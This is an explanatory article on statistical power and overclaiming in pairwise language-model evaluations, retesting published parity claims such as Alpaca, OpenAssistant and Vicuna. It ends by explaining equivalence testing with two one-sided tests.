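# Statistical power and overclaiming in head-to-head comparisons of language models

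## What a head-to-head comparison measures

In a head-to-head comparison, two language models answer the same prompts and a judge says which answer is better. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a prompt is the text a user gives them. Where a question has one right answer, a program can mark each model separately. A letter of complaint or advice on building a campfire has no answer key, and Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Chatbot Arena* that testers then usually have to rely on people comparing answers in pairs. Comparing answers is also easier than marking them because it needs no grading scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in a later paper on the same project, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, collected votes from tens of thousands of strangers, who would be hard to hold to a single scale.

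The result of a head-to-head comparison is a count of how often judges preferred each model. If model A wins 90 of 100 comparisons, few people would dispute that the judges preferred it. Counts near 50–50 cause more trouble, because developers often read them as proof that the two models are equally good. A parity claim is a statement that two models are equal, comparable or on a par. Whether a near-even count supports a parity claim depends on what the count measures and how precisely.

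### From prompt to verdict

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public voting site that illustrates the usual steps of a head-to-head comparison. A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and displays their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can vote for the better answer, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models before deciding. The site reveals the names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, and the site draws a new pair of models after every vote.

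Visitors vote blind, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If they knew, a vote might reflect a developer's reputation as much as the answer. Models sometimes reveal their identity, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations containing names such as GPT, Claude or OpenAI.

The order of the answers also needs care. Some judges favour whichever answer they read first, and if A's answer always came first, A would gain votes from its position. Testers therefore shuffle the order for each prompt, so that the bias, though still present, helps both models equally.

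The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, but its meaning is unclear unless the tester states how ties are counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the judges prefer model A 45 times, prefer model B 35 times and declare 20 ties. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), a study of ranking methods for language models, counts each tie as half a win, which would give A a win rate of 55%. Dropping the ties gives 45 out of 80, or 56%. Keeping the ties in the total but not counting them as wins gives 45%, which a careless reader could mistake for a loss to B. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties and describes this as the best case for the tester, because the remaining votes carry the most information about which model is ahead.

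The observed win rate estimates the true win rate p, which is the probability that a judge from the same pool prefers A's answer to a prompt from the same pool. Lee calls p − ½ the preference margin, written δ, so a true win rate of 60% is a margin of 0.10. The true win rate is defined for a particular pool of judges and a particular pool of prompts. Programmers judging answers to coding questions and teachers judging lesson plans could produce different true win rates for the same two models without either group being wrong.

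A win rate does not measure absolute quality, so two poor models can split the votes evenly. In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues noted that a version of GPT-4 had a higher Arena rating than Vicuna-33B, a smaller model, but that the rating did not show whether GPT-4 made things up 1% of the time or 50%. They also objected that a single verdict of "better" merges several qualities. In their example, a judge comparing two answers on how to get the smell out of gym shoes may reasonably prefer the one with two quick remedies for its brevity or the one with seven for its detail. They instead had judges score each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness.

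### Who does the judging

The judge can be a person recruited for the test, another language model, or a member of the public. Zheng and colleagues compare early examples of all three. Human judges evaluated Alpaca, a Stanford model. To evaluate Vicuna, the group behind Arena used OpenAI's GPT-4 both to write the questions and to judge the answers. In Arena, users wrote the prompts and judged the answers.

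Recruited people can follow instructions and bring expertise, but paying for a few hundred judgments may exhaust a budget. A language model can judge thousands of pairs quickly. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this type, a model such as GPT-4 compares every new system with one fixed reference model, so all win rates are against the same opponent. However, the judging model's biases, which may differ from people's, affect every verdict.

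Public voting sites gather more votes than most testers could pay for. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, and the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) dated 22 November is based on 9,241,799. But nobody selects the voters or the prompts, so a win rate from such a site describes the preferences of the people who chose to vote, on the prompts they chose to enter. In Chiang and colleagues' data, for example, 77% of the conversations were in English.

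### From many results to one rating

That leaderboard lists 427 models, which makes about 91,000 possible pairs. Even nine million votes, spread evenly, would leave only around a hundred for each pair. Arena therefore pools the results with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each language model a single number for its strength and assumes that only the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. A computer then finds the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from the site with the constants of the chess scale, 10 and 400. On that scale, with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected win rate is

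P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In November 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The 7-point gap gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51.0% against Argon. Against the fifteenth-place model, 34 points below Carbon, its expected win rate is still only 54.9%. The preference margin between any two of the top fifteen models is therefore 0.05 or less.

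Elo, the chess system from which the scale comes, uses the same curve but adjusts both ratings after every game, by more when the result is more surprising. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that started the site, announced the change from Elo to Bradley–Terry, and Chiang and colleagues explained that the newer scores are better for statistical estimation. Neither Elo nor Bradley–Terry can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

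Ties affect ratings as well as win rates. In one snapshot of Arena's text leaderboard, the top model has 4,273 votes and is rated 87 points above the hundredth. When Arena excludes ties, the top model has 3,309 votes and the gap is 113 points.

### Sampling error

Suppose a developer runs a small test of its own, with 100 prompts, a blind judge and no ties, and model A wins 55 to 45. Another 100 prompts from the same source would probably give a different count, perhaps 51 to 49 or 60 to 40, although neither model has changed. This variation is sampling error. The standard error measures its usual size, that is, how far the win rate in one such test typically lies from the true win rate. For an observed win rate p̂ from n independent comparisons,

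standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.050

or five percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the developer repeated the whole test many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. Here the interval runs from 45.2% to 64.8%. Model A may be slightly worse than B, or it may win almost two times out of three.

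Real data show the same imprecision. In results published by Chiang and colleagues, Mistral Medium beat Llama 2 13B in 73% of 51 battles, but beat the smaller Llama 2 7B in only 60% of 40. The smaller Llama was probably not the stronger opponent. With 40 battles the standard error is nearly eight points, so chance can easily produce a lower win rate against the weaker model. In the same table, Mistral Medium won 50% of 566 battles against a version of GPT-4. Even with that many battles, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 54%, so the two models may not be equally strong.

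### Significance and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference, which here means p = 0.5. The tester calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as uneven as the one observed. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a 55–45 split or a more uneven one about 37% of the time, so 55 wins are not enough to reject the null hypothesis. By convention, testers reject it and call the difference statistically significant when this probability is below 5%, which in 100 comparisons requires at least 61 wins for one model.

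Two equal models will occasionally split 61 to 39 by luck, and the tester will then report a difference that does not exist. The 5% threshold limits how often these false positives happen, but not how often the test misses a real difference because the better model wins fewer than 61 comparisons. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. A test of 100 comparisons reliably detects only large differences. If A's true win rate is 55%, the test reaches significance only about one time in seven. The power rises to 46% at a true win rate of 60%, and to 98% at 70%.

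The developer with the 55–45 result may therefore report "no significant difference" but not "no difference". Two equal models would usually produce a non-significant count, but a pair in which one model has a true win rate of 55% would also produce one six times out of seven. Lee makes the same argument with an Arena pair whose win rate was 56% in a pilot of 50 votes. Detecting a difference of that size with 90% power would take roughly 730 votes, and a typical pair has 500 or fewer, so a failure to find a difference reflects the limited number of votes and is not evidence of equality. The 730 is a rough guide at best, because the pilot win rate has a standard error of seven points. Evidence of equality requires an equivalence test, in which the tester states beforehand how large a difference would still count as equal.

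Leaderboards have the same wording problem. In the snapshot with ties, Arena gives the first model 1526 ± 10 points and the second 1522 ± 5. The two intervals overlap, so the votes do not establish which model is stronger. Arena's *ranking method* turns the intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst place each model could occupy given the uncertainty in all the scores. Both of these models have a spread of 1 to 3, and Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied. A tie in this sense means only that the votes so far have not separated the models, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding that they are equally good.

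### Random error and bias

The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. On Arena, the second-ranked model has nearly five times as many votes as the first (20,779 against 4,273), and its interval is half as wide. If the developer's hypothetical test had run to 10,000 comparisons with the same 55% win rate, the interval would have narrowed to between 54% and 56%, and there would be little doubt that the judges preferred A.

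Bias is an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time, and more data does not reduce it. Suppose A and B are equally good in substance, but A writes longer answers and the judges favour length enough to raise A's win rate from 50% to 55%. A test of 100 comparisons will usually miss this. A test of 10,000 will show a highly significant win for A, with a narrow interval around 55%, even though the developer wanted to compare substance, for which the correct figure is 50%. The standard error covers only random variation from sampling. Prompts that differ from what users ask, or a judge who recognises one model's style, can move the result by any amount without widening the interval.

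Bias can also hide a difference. If B gains five points for better substance and A gains five for longer answers, the vote split will approach 50–50 as votes accumulate. The developer will then have a very precise estimate of a tie, even though B's answers are better in substance.

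## What became of published claims of parity

A parity claim fails when a larger or independent test shows that the models are further apart than the developer claimed. Developers seldom stated how close they meant, so applying this definition takes some judgment. A generous reading of "equal" is a true win rate between 45% and 55%. The claim has failed if the whole 95% interval from a retest lies outside that range, and has held if the whole interval lies inside it. Otherwise, or if two retests contradict each other, the question is open. A statistically significant difference in a retest is not enough to refute the claim, because a very large test can detect a difference too small for any user to notice.

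The best-documented claims come from the spring of 2023. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could run on their own machines. Small teams trained it further on example conversations (fine-tuned it) until it behaved like a chatbot, then compared the result with OpenAI's products.

### Alpaca and text-davinci-003

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford introduced a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it from LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers that they had generated with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3.5 series. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. They then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003, the same model it had been trained to imitate. The five student authors judged pairs of answers blind. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, and the team concluded that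 the two had "very similar performance".

The prompts came from the self-instruct evaluation set, which covers everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. They also noted that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003, and gave the example of Alpaca naming the wrong capital for Tanzania.

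Ninety wins in 179 comparisons is a win rate of 50.3%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 58%. The self-instruct set has 252 prompts, and the team did not report results for the other 73. If those were ties, and each tie counts as half a win, the interval narrows to about 45% to 55%.

Within months, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported a larger test in *AlpacaFarm*. They compared a range of models with text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts, using 16 paid crowdworkers as judges. Judging one model cost $242. A model with the same LLaMA base and 52,000 training examples as Alpaca won 40.7% of its comparisons, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which gives an interval of 37% to 44%. The whole interval is below 45%, so the claim of parity failed.

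All eight people who wrote the Alpaca announcement also co-wrote *AlpacaFarm*. The retest, though larger, was therefore not independent, but its authors had no obvious reason to want Alpaca to score low.

Sampling error could plausibly account for as much as eight points of the drop from 50.3% to 40.7%, but something else probably changed as well. The standard error of the difference is 4.1 points, so if only chance separated the two tests, a gap of 9.6 points or more would occur about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the real change is roughly 2 to 18 points.

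The prompts are the most likely explanation. Only 252 of the 805 came from the self-instruct set, and the rest came from four other collections, including questions that people had put to the chatbots of OpenAssistant and Anthropic. If Alpaca had again won half of its comparisons on the self-instruct prompts, a win rate of 36% on the other 553 would produce the overall 40.7%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide some independent support for this in *AlpacaEval*. They took 80 prompts from each of the five collections and found that the self-instruct prompts were the worst at separating models of different quality. They did not establish why, but a set of prompts on which most models perform similarly will tend to produce near-even counts.

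The change of judges is a weaker explanation. Dubois and colleagues started with 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the authors' verdicts more than 70% of the time, so the new judges had similar tastes to the old ones. Careless judging cannot explain the drop either, because random verdicts push a win rate towards 50%. The five original judges, who had spent weeks with Alpaca's answers, may still have recognised its style even without a label.

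The same eight Stanford researchers then published AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 replaced the crowdworkers. Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003 fell to 26.5%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. This second drop, of 14 points, is about six times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The 805 prompts were almost the same as before, except that the team merged two parts of some self-instruct prompts into one. Other models changed as well:

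| Model | Win rate in AlpacaFarm, human judges | Win rate in AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B or its equivalent | 40.7% | 26.5% |
| LLaMA 7B further trained on human feedback | 55.1% | 41.2% |
| text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model | 32.5% | 15.2% |
| ChatGPT | 52.9% | 86.1% |

The first three models lost between 14 and 17 points each. Because models with such different histories fell by similar amounts, the cause is more likely to be something they shared, such as the opponent or the judge, both of which had changed. In AlpacaFarm, most models could write at most 300 tokens (word pieces), or a little over 200 words. For AlpacaEval, the team raised the limit to 2,000 tokens and regenerated the answers of the opponent, text-davinci-003, allowing them to be longer. The new judge, GPT-4, favoured longer answers, choosing them 68% of the time when the lengths differed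 noticeably, compared with 64% for people.

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and it roughly matched text-davinci-003. Without that instruction, its win rate rose by 33 points. Under the limit, human judges had also placed a small LLaMA model with extra training slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55.1% and 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues attributed this to the limit and to the judges' preference for long answers, rather than claiming parity.

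Alpaca's second drop probably came more from the longer reference answers and the new instructions to GPT-4 than from replacing people with language models as judges. Within AlpacaFarm, a pool of 13 simulated judges built from language models gave Alpaca 39.2%, only 1.5 points less than the crowdworkers did. The team introduced the longer answers and the new instructions at the same time, so the published figures cannot separate their effects. Li and colleagues warned that results from the two tests are not comparable, so the case against Alpaca's parity rests on the crowdworkers' 40.7% rather than the later 26.5%.

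### OpenAssistant and GPT-3.5

OpenAssistant was a project in which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and ranked example conversations for training chatbots. In the abstract of the first version of its 2023 paper, the team reported that people preferred its model in 48.3% of comparisons and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, in 51.7%. The team described the two as "comparably preferred".

This claim rested on far more votes than Alpaca's. The team collected 7,042 comparisons from 348 submissions, and 5,889 remained after it dropped the ties. It reported a 95% interval of 48.3% ± 1.28 points. That interval is well inside the range from 45% to 55%, so the original study would have been good evidence of equal preference if the votes had been independent.

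The votes were not independent, because many people judged answers to the same prompts. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, the OpenAssistant model did unusually well on some outlier prompts, and leaving them out reduces its share of the votes to about 40%. Even if the model won every vote on those prompts, they must have received at least about one vote in seven for their removal to lower its share by eight points. When a result depends so heavily on a few prompts, its confidence interval is much wider than the number of votes suggests. Statisticians call this problem clustering.

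At the time, heise online also suggested that people may have preferred OpenAssistant partly because it refused fewer requests than ChatGPT. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticised the claim that an open model could now compete with GPT-3.5-turbo, and one of the main developers conceded that the evaluation measured only human preferences.

The second version of *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) no longer mentions the preference study in its abstract or main results, and claims only that its training data improve models over the versions without it. It reports scores for a version of the 12-billion-parameter model from the same family as the one in the study. This model solved 10% of the programming problems in HumanEval, a standard test, and ChatGPT solved 72%. On OpenAI's own collection of tests, the model scored 0.10 and ChatGPT scored 0.87. Kilcher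 and colleagues concluded that open models came close to ChatGPT on some benchmarks and trailed far behind on others.

Their results also show that a model can rate highly in head-to-head comparisons and still do poorly at programming. One of their larger models, built on Falcon-40B, was rated above ChatGPT (1192 against 1110) on a scale devised by the group behind Vicuna, but it solved only 9% of the HumanEval programming problems.

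Public votes provide a retest of the preference itself. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) used about 13,000 votes from the site that became Arena. It rated GPT-3.5-turbo at 1155 and OpenAssistant's 12-billion-parameter model at 928. On this rating scale, a gap of 227 points means that OpenAssistant would win about 21% of the time. A 45% win rate would require a gap of only 35 points, and errors in the early ratings are unlikely to explain the difference. The claim therefore counts as a failure, although LMSYS may have used a different version of the model from the one in the original study.

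### Vicuna and Guanaco

Two other claims that spring were stated as a percentage of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced a 13-billion-parameter chatbot with "more than 90%" of the quality of ChatGPT and of Google's Bard. A footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on only 80 questions, and LMSYS did not shuffle the order of the answers, which leaves room for position bias.

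Two months later, *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) made a stronger claim. The paper introduced a way to fine-tune large models with less memory and reported that its largest model, Guanaco-65B, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the same 80 questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

A percentage of this kind is a ratio of scores and does not translate into a win rate, so a later head-to-head comparison cannot directly confirm or refute "90%", but it can show whether the models were equal. AlpacaEval allows such a check because every model faced the same opponent, text-davinci-003, on the same 805 prompts. ChatGPT won 86.1% of its comparisons, Guanaco-65B 71.8% and Vicuna-13B 70.4%, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. ChatGPT's leads of 14 and 16 points are too large to be due to chance.

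These figures can also give an estimate of how the models would have done against each other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that Guanaco beats ChatGPT are Guanaco's odds against the common opponent divided by ChatGPT's:

(0.718/0.282) / (0.861/0.139) = 2.55/6.19 ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 correspond to a win rate of 29%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 35% based on the standard errors. The same calculation gives Vicuna a win rate of 28%. Both estimates assume that success against one opponent predicts success against another, which is not always true of language models. Li and colleagues also observed that AlpacaEval showed wider gaps between open models and OpenAI's than other leaderboards did. The judge was made by OpenAI and may have favored answers in the style of OpenAI's models.

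Other evidence about Vicuna supports the same conclusion. In the early Arena ratings, Vicuna-13B was rated 1083, 72 points below GPT-3.5-turbo, which implies a 40% win rate against that model. This may overstate Vicuna's strength. The same ratings implied that GPT-4 would beat Vicuna 75% of the time, but GPT-4 won 82% in LMSYS's count of the votes between them, excluding ties. LMSYS, which had made the original claim, now wrote of a substantial gap between the three commercial models and all the open ones. Vicuna was clearly not ChatGPT's equal, but LMSYS had never claimed that it was, and its "90%" was too vague to test.

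The evidence on Guanaco conflicts. Its developers also had GPT-4 compare models on 953 prompts from OpenAssistant's data, and Wizwand's *Response Generation on Open Assistant 953 prompts (test)* lists the resulting ratings. ChatGPT had 1015 points and Guanaco-65B had 1008, which implies a 49% win rate for Guanaco. Vicuna-13B had 936 points, which implies a 39% win rate against ChatGPT, close to the 40% from Arena's human voters. The ratings therefore seem reasonable for at least one model. However, Guanaco was trained on OpenAssistant's conversations, so prompts from the same source may have suited it better than AlpacaEval's mixture did. On the available evidence, Guanaco came close to ChatGPT on OpenAssistant's prompts but fell well short on AlpacaEval's.

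### Claude and GPT-4

In May 2023, LMSYS reported that Claude, Anthropic's first model, had won 32 of 66 untied Arena votes against GPT-4. This was the most even result in Arena's early weeks, and LMSYS called Claude "highly competitive" with GPT-4.

Claude won 32 of the 66 untied votes against GPT-4, or 48.5%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%, so either model might have been well ahead. The ratings in the same post drew on the votes for all 13 models and put Claude 50 points below GPT-4, which corresponds to a win rate of 43%. If that was the true rate, a test with 66 untied votes would have detected the difference only about one time in six.

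The gap is wider on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 and Claude won 88.4%. By the Bradley–Terry calculation, Claude would have a 27% chance against GPT-4. But GPT-4 was also the judge. Li and colleagues found that language models tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves, and that the standing of OpenAI's models changed considerably when Claude judged instead. The AlpacaEval result is therefore weak evidence about this pair. GPT-4 was probably ahead, though perhaps by too little to contradict "highly competitive", and the question of parity remains open.

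### Imitating ChatGPT

Alpaca and Vicuna were both trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and their apparent success suggested that a small team could catch up with a large company by imitation. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024). They collected ChatGPT's answers from the internet: about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from chat servers. They then fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of this text, up to 150 million tokens.

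They then ran a blind head-to-head comparison with ChatGPT. About 70 crowdworkers judged answers to 255 prompts and could choose either answer or call them equal. The team removed prompts that closely resembled the training data. It also removed programming and non-English prompts, because crowdworkers could not judge those reliably. The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

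The 70% "equal or better" figure flatters the imitation model because it counts every tie in that model's favor. With ties counted as half a win, the model's win rate could be anywhere from 35%, if all of the 70% were ties, to 70%, if none were. Still, ChatGPT won outright in only about 30% of the comparisons, and Gudibande and colleagues wrote that the quality of the imitation model's answers had surprised them at first.

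On tests with right answers, however, training LLaMA on ChatGPT's conversations did not improve its scores. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Scores in general knowledge, programming and school mathematics did not improve either. More training text of the same kind did not help, but starting from a larger model did.

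The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which both models answer a question about two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but the imitation model's is wrong throughout. A crowdworker without training in the subject could not easily have told the difference. The trends were the same when GPT-4 was the judge, although it preferred ChatGPT somewhat more often.

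The crowdworkers were asked what they preferred, and they may have answered correctly. The study refutes the inference many readers made from equal preference to equal ability, but not the claim of equal preference on ordinary prompts. ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during its training, which would inflate its scores, as the authors note. But this cannot explain why LLaMA's own score fell from 20% to 15%, because that comparison does not involve ChatGPT's score.

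Imitation did work on narrow tasks. When the team trained the larger model on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. A claim of parity on that task alone would have been much closer to the truth than the general claim the crowdworkers' verdicts seemed to support.

A larger sample would not have fixed the weakness in the Berkeley comparison, because more crowdworkers of the same kind would still have missed most of the factual errors.

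### Human parity in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had a similar dispute five years earlier. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft announced that their system translated news as well as people did. They defined parity as "no statistically significant difference" between the scores of the human and machine translations, so a small or noisy test makes parity easier to reach.

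The team had asked bilingual crowdworkers to score one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the translations to professional translators, who compared them in pairs. The professionals preferred the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. If a machine translates the same name or term in two ways, neither sentence looks wrong by itself, and only a reader of the whole text notices the inconsistency.

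Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that part of the Chinese test material had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. When they restricted the comparison to texts originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling the human translations from the machine's.

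Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, added that a tie means little without enough statistical power. They recommended leaving out text that had already been translated and calculated how large a sample such evaluations need.

The 2018 claim of parity in translation failed by its own definition, since independent researchers found significant differences under stricter conditions. The rebuttals did not establish whether professionals could have told the translations apart on single sentences from the original test. As with the imitation models, the parity resulted at least partly from the conditions under which the judges worked.

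### A recent claim

Developers and evaluators still describe near-even counts as parity, although some now publish the uncertainty next to the claim. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (June 2026) compared four AI systems on questions from medical practice and described Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as "at near parity" in accuracy. Gemini's answer was preferred in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude's in 26.4%, with no preference in the other 45%.

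The published 95% intervals are 21% to 36% for Gemini and 19% to 34% for Claude. With ties as half a win, Gemini's win rate is 51%. About 140 independent comparisons would produce intervals this wide, and a sample of that size leaves the win rate uncertain by about six points either way, from 45% to 57%. The result rules out a large advantage for either model. It fits true equality well and a modest lead for Gemini almost as well. Readers can work this out because the intervals were published, whereas Taori and colleagues published none for Alpaca. The best-known dispute of 2025, over Meta's Llama 4, was less about sample size than about a special version of the model that Meta had tuned for conversation.

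### How often parity claims fail

Of the six retested claims above, those for Alpaca, OpenAssistant and machine translation failed. The other three remain open, because LMSYS's "90%" for Vicuna has no testable meaning, the evidence on Guanaco conflicts, and there were too few votes on Claude and GPT-4.

Three of the six claims failed, but the failure rate for all parity claims is unknown because nobody has counted how many developers have made. The six are well known largely because they were surprising or disputed, and surprising claims are more likely than ordinary ones to be wrong. A team that repeats a comparison and gets the same answer also has less to publish than a team that overturns it. If developers had made just 100 parity claims, three known failures would be compatible with any failure rate from 3% upwards.

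The six cases are also not independent of one another. Three of the models descend from LLaMA. The retests of Vicuna, Guanaco and Claude all rely partly on AlpacaEval, so a fault in it would affect several verdicts. GPT-4, the judge in AlpacaEval, also judged the original tests of Vicuna and Guanaco.

A proper estimate of how many parity claims hold up would require someone to list claims before knowing how they turned out, then repeat every comparison. Experience with human evaluations in general suggests that this would be difficult. In the ReproHum project, laboratories set out to repeat human evaluations from published research on language processing. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, reported that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. They then selected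 experiments to repeat, and in all but one found flaws that made it doubtful whether repeating them was worthwhile. Their sample covered many kinds of human evaluation, so the 13% is not a figure for parity claims, but it does suggest that many published comparisons would be hard to check, whether or not their claims are sound.

In the table, "implied" marks a win rate calculated from ratings or from results against a common opponent.

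| Claim | Original sample | Original judge | Retest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B is very similar to text-davinci-003 (90 wins to 89) | 179 comparisons | Five student authors | Dubois and colleagues: 40.7% on 805 prompts, human judges | Failed |
| OpenAssistant's model is comparable to GPT-3.5-turbo (48.3%) | 5,889 untied votes, many on the same prompts | Online participants | LMSYS: 21% implied by public votes | Failed, unless the versions differed greatly |
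| Vicuna-13B has more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality | 80 questions | GPT-4 | LMSYS: 40% implied; Li and colleagues: 28% implied | Open as worded; not equal to ChatGPT |
| Guanaco-65B has 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance | 80 questions | GPT-4 | Li and colleagues: 29% implied; Wizwand: 49% implied, from the developers' own test | Open |
| Claude is highly competitive with GPT-4 (32 wins in 66) | 66 untied votes | Visitors to Arena | LMSYS: 43% implied by all votes; Li and colleagues: 27% implied, with GPT-4 as judge | Open |
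| Machine translation of Chinese news equals human translation | News sentences, scored singly | Bilingual crowdworkers | Läubli and colleagues, Toral and colleagues: human translation better under stricter conditions | Failed |

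## What a claim of parity has to show

Developers who claimed parity in 2023 seldom defined "equal". Medical researchers met the same problem when they compared new drugs with established ones. Their regulators now expect anyone who claims that two treatments are equal to state in advance the largest difference that would still count as equal, called the equivalence margin. In a head-to-head comparison, a margin of 5 points means that any true win rate from 45% to 55% counts as equal, so one model may win up to ten more comparisons in every hundred than the other, on average.

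### Better, not worse, or equal

A comparison of models A and B can support three claims. Superiority means that A is better than B. Non-inferiority means that A is not worse than B by more than a margin m, and equivalence means that the two differ by less than m in either direction. The tester has to reject a different null hypothesis for each. With p for A's true win rate:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Where the whole confidence interval must lie |
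|---|---|---|
| Superiority | p ≤ 50% | Above 50% |
| Non-inferiority | p ≤ 50% − m | Above 50% − m |
| Equivalence | p ≤ 50% − m, or p ≥ 50% + m | Between 50% − m and 50% + m |

A test of non-inferiority or equivalence starts from the assumption that a difference of at least m exists. With few votes, the tester will usually fail to reject that assumption, and so cannot claim parity. A small test therefore no longer favours a developer who wants to announce a tie. The international guideline ICH E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, explicitly rules out inferring equivalence or non-inferiority from a non-significant difference.

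A buyer asked to pay more for model A needs evidence that it is superior. Evidence of non-inferiority is enough for a buyer who wants to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one, because it does no harm if the cheaper model turns out to be better. Fleming (2007) describes the aim of such trials in medicine as ruling out that the new treatment is "unacceptably worse" than the standard one. A regulator deciding whether findings about one version of a model still apply to a modified version may need evidence of equivalence, because a large change in either direction would mean that the findings no longer apply.

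A model can be significantly worse than another and still equivalent to it within a chosen margin. OpenAssistant's 48.3%, taken at face value, was significantly below 50% but well inside a 5-point margin. *NOLLI* (2026) used puzzles in English and Korean to test whether each of 12 models did equally well in both languages, with a margin of 10 percentage points. All 12 passed, although a separate test detected differences of up to 4.8 points for four of them.

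### Two one-sided tests

The usual test of equivalence consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. We can apply it, with a margin of 10 points, to the comparison in which Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca's observed win rate p̂ is 50.3%, with a standard error of 3.74 points.

1. Assume that Alpaca's true win rate is only 40%. The observed rate is 10.3 points higher, or 2.75 standard errors. Chance would produce a result at least this high about 0.3% of the time.
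2. Assume that the true win rate is 60%. The observed rate is 9.7 points lower, or 2.60 standard errors. Chance would produce a result at least this low about 0.5% of the time.
3. Both probabilities are below 5%, so the tester rejects both assumptions and may claim equivalence within 10 points.

With a margin of 5 points, the limits are 45% and 55%. The observed rate is 1.41 standard errors from the lower limit and 1.26 from the upper one, which correspond to one-sided probabilities of 8% and 10%. The tester can't reject either limit as the true rate, so the claim of equivalence fails. The test is too small to show whether the models differ by more than 5 points.

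Running two tests does not double the risk of a false claim. The true win rate cannot be below 40% and above 60% at once, so at most one of the two assumptions can be true, and the tester has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

A confidence interval gives the same answer in one step. Each one-sided test at the 5% level requires p̂ to be more than 1.645 standard errors inside its limit. Both conditions hold exactly when the interval

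p̂ ± 1.645 × standard error

lies wholly inside the margin. This is a 90% interval, because it leaves out 5% on each side. For Alpaca it runs from 44.1% to 56.4%, which fits between 40% and 60% but not between 45% and 55%.

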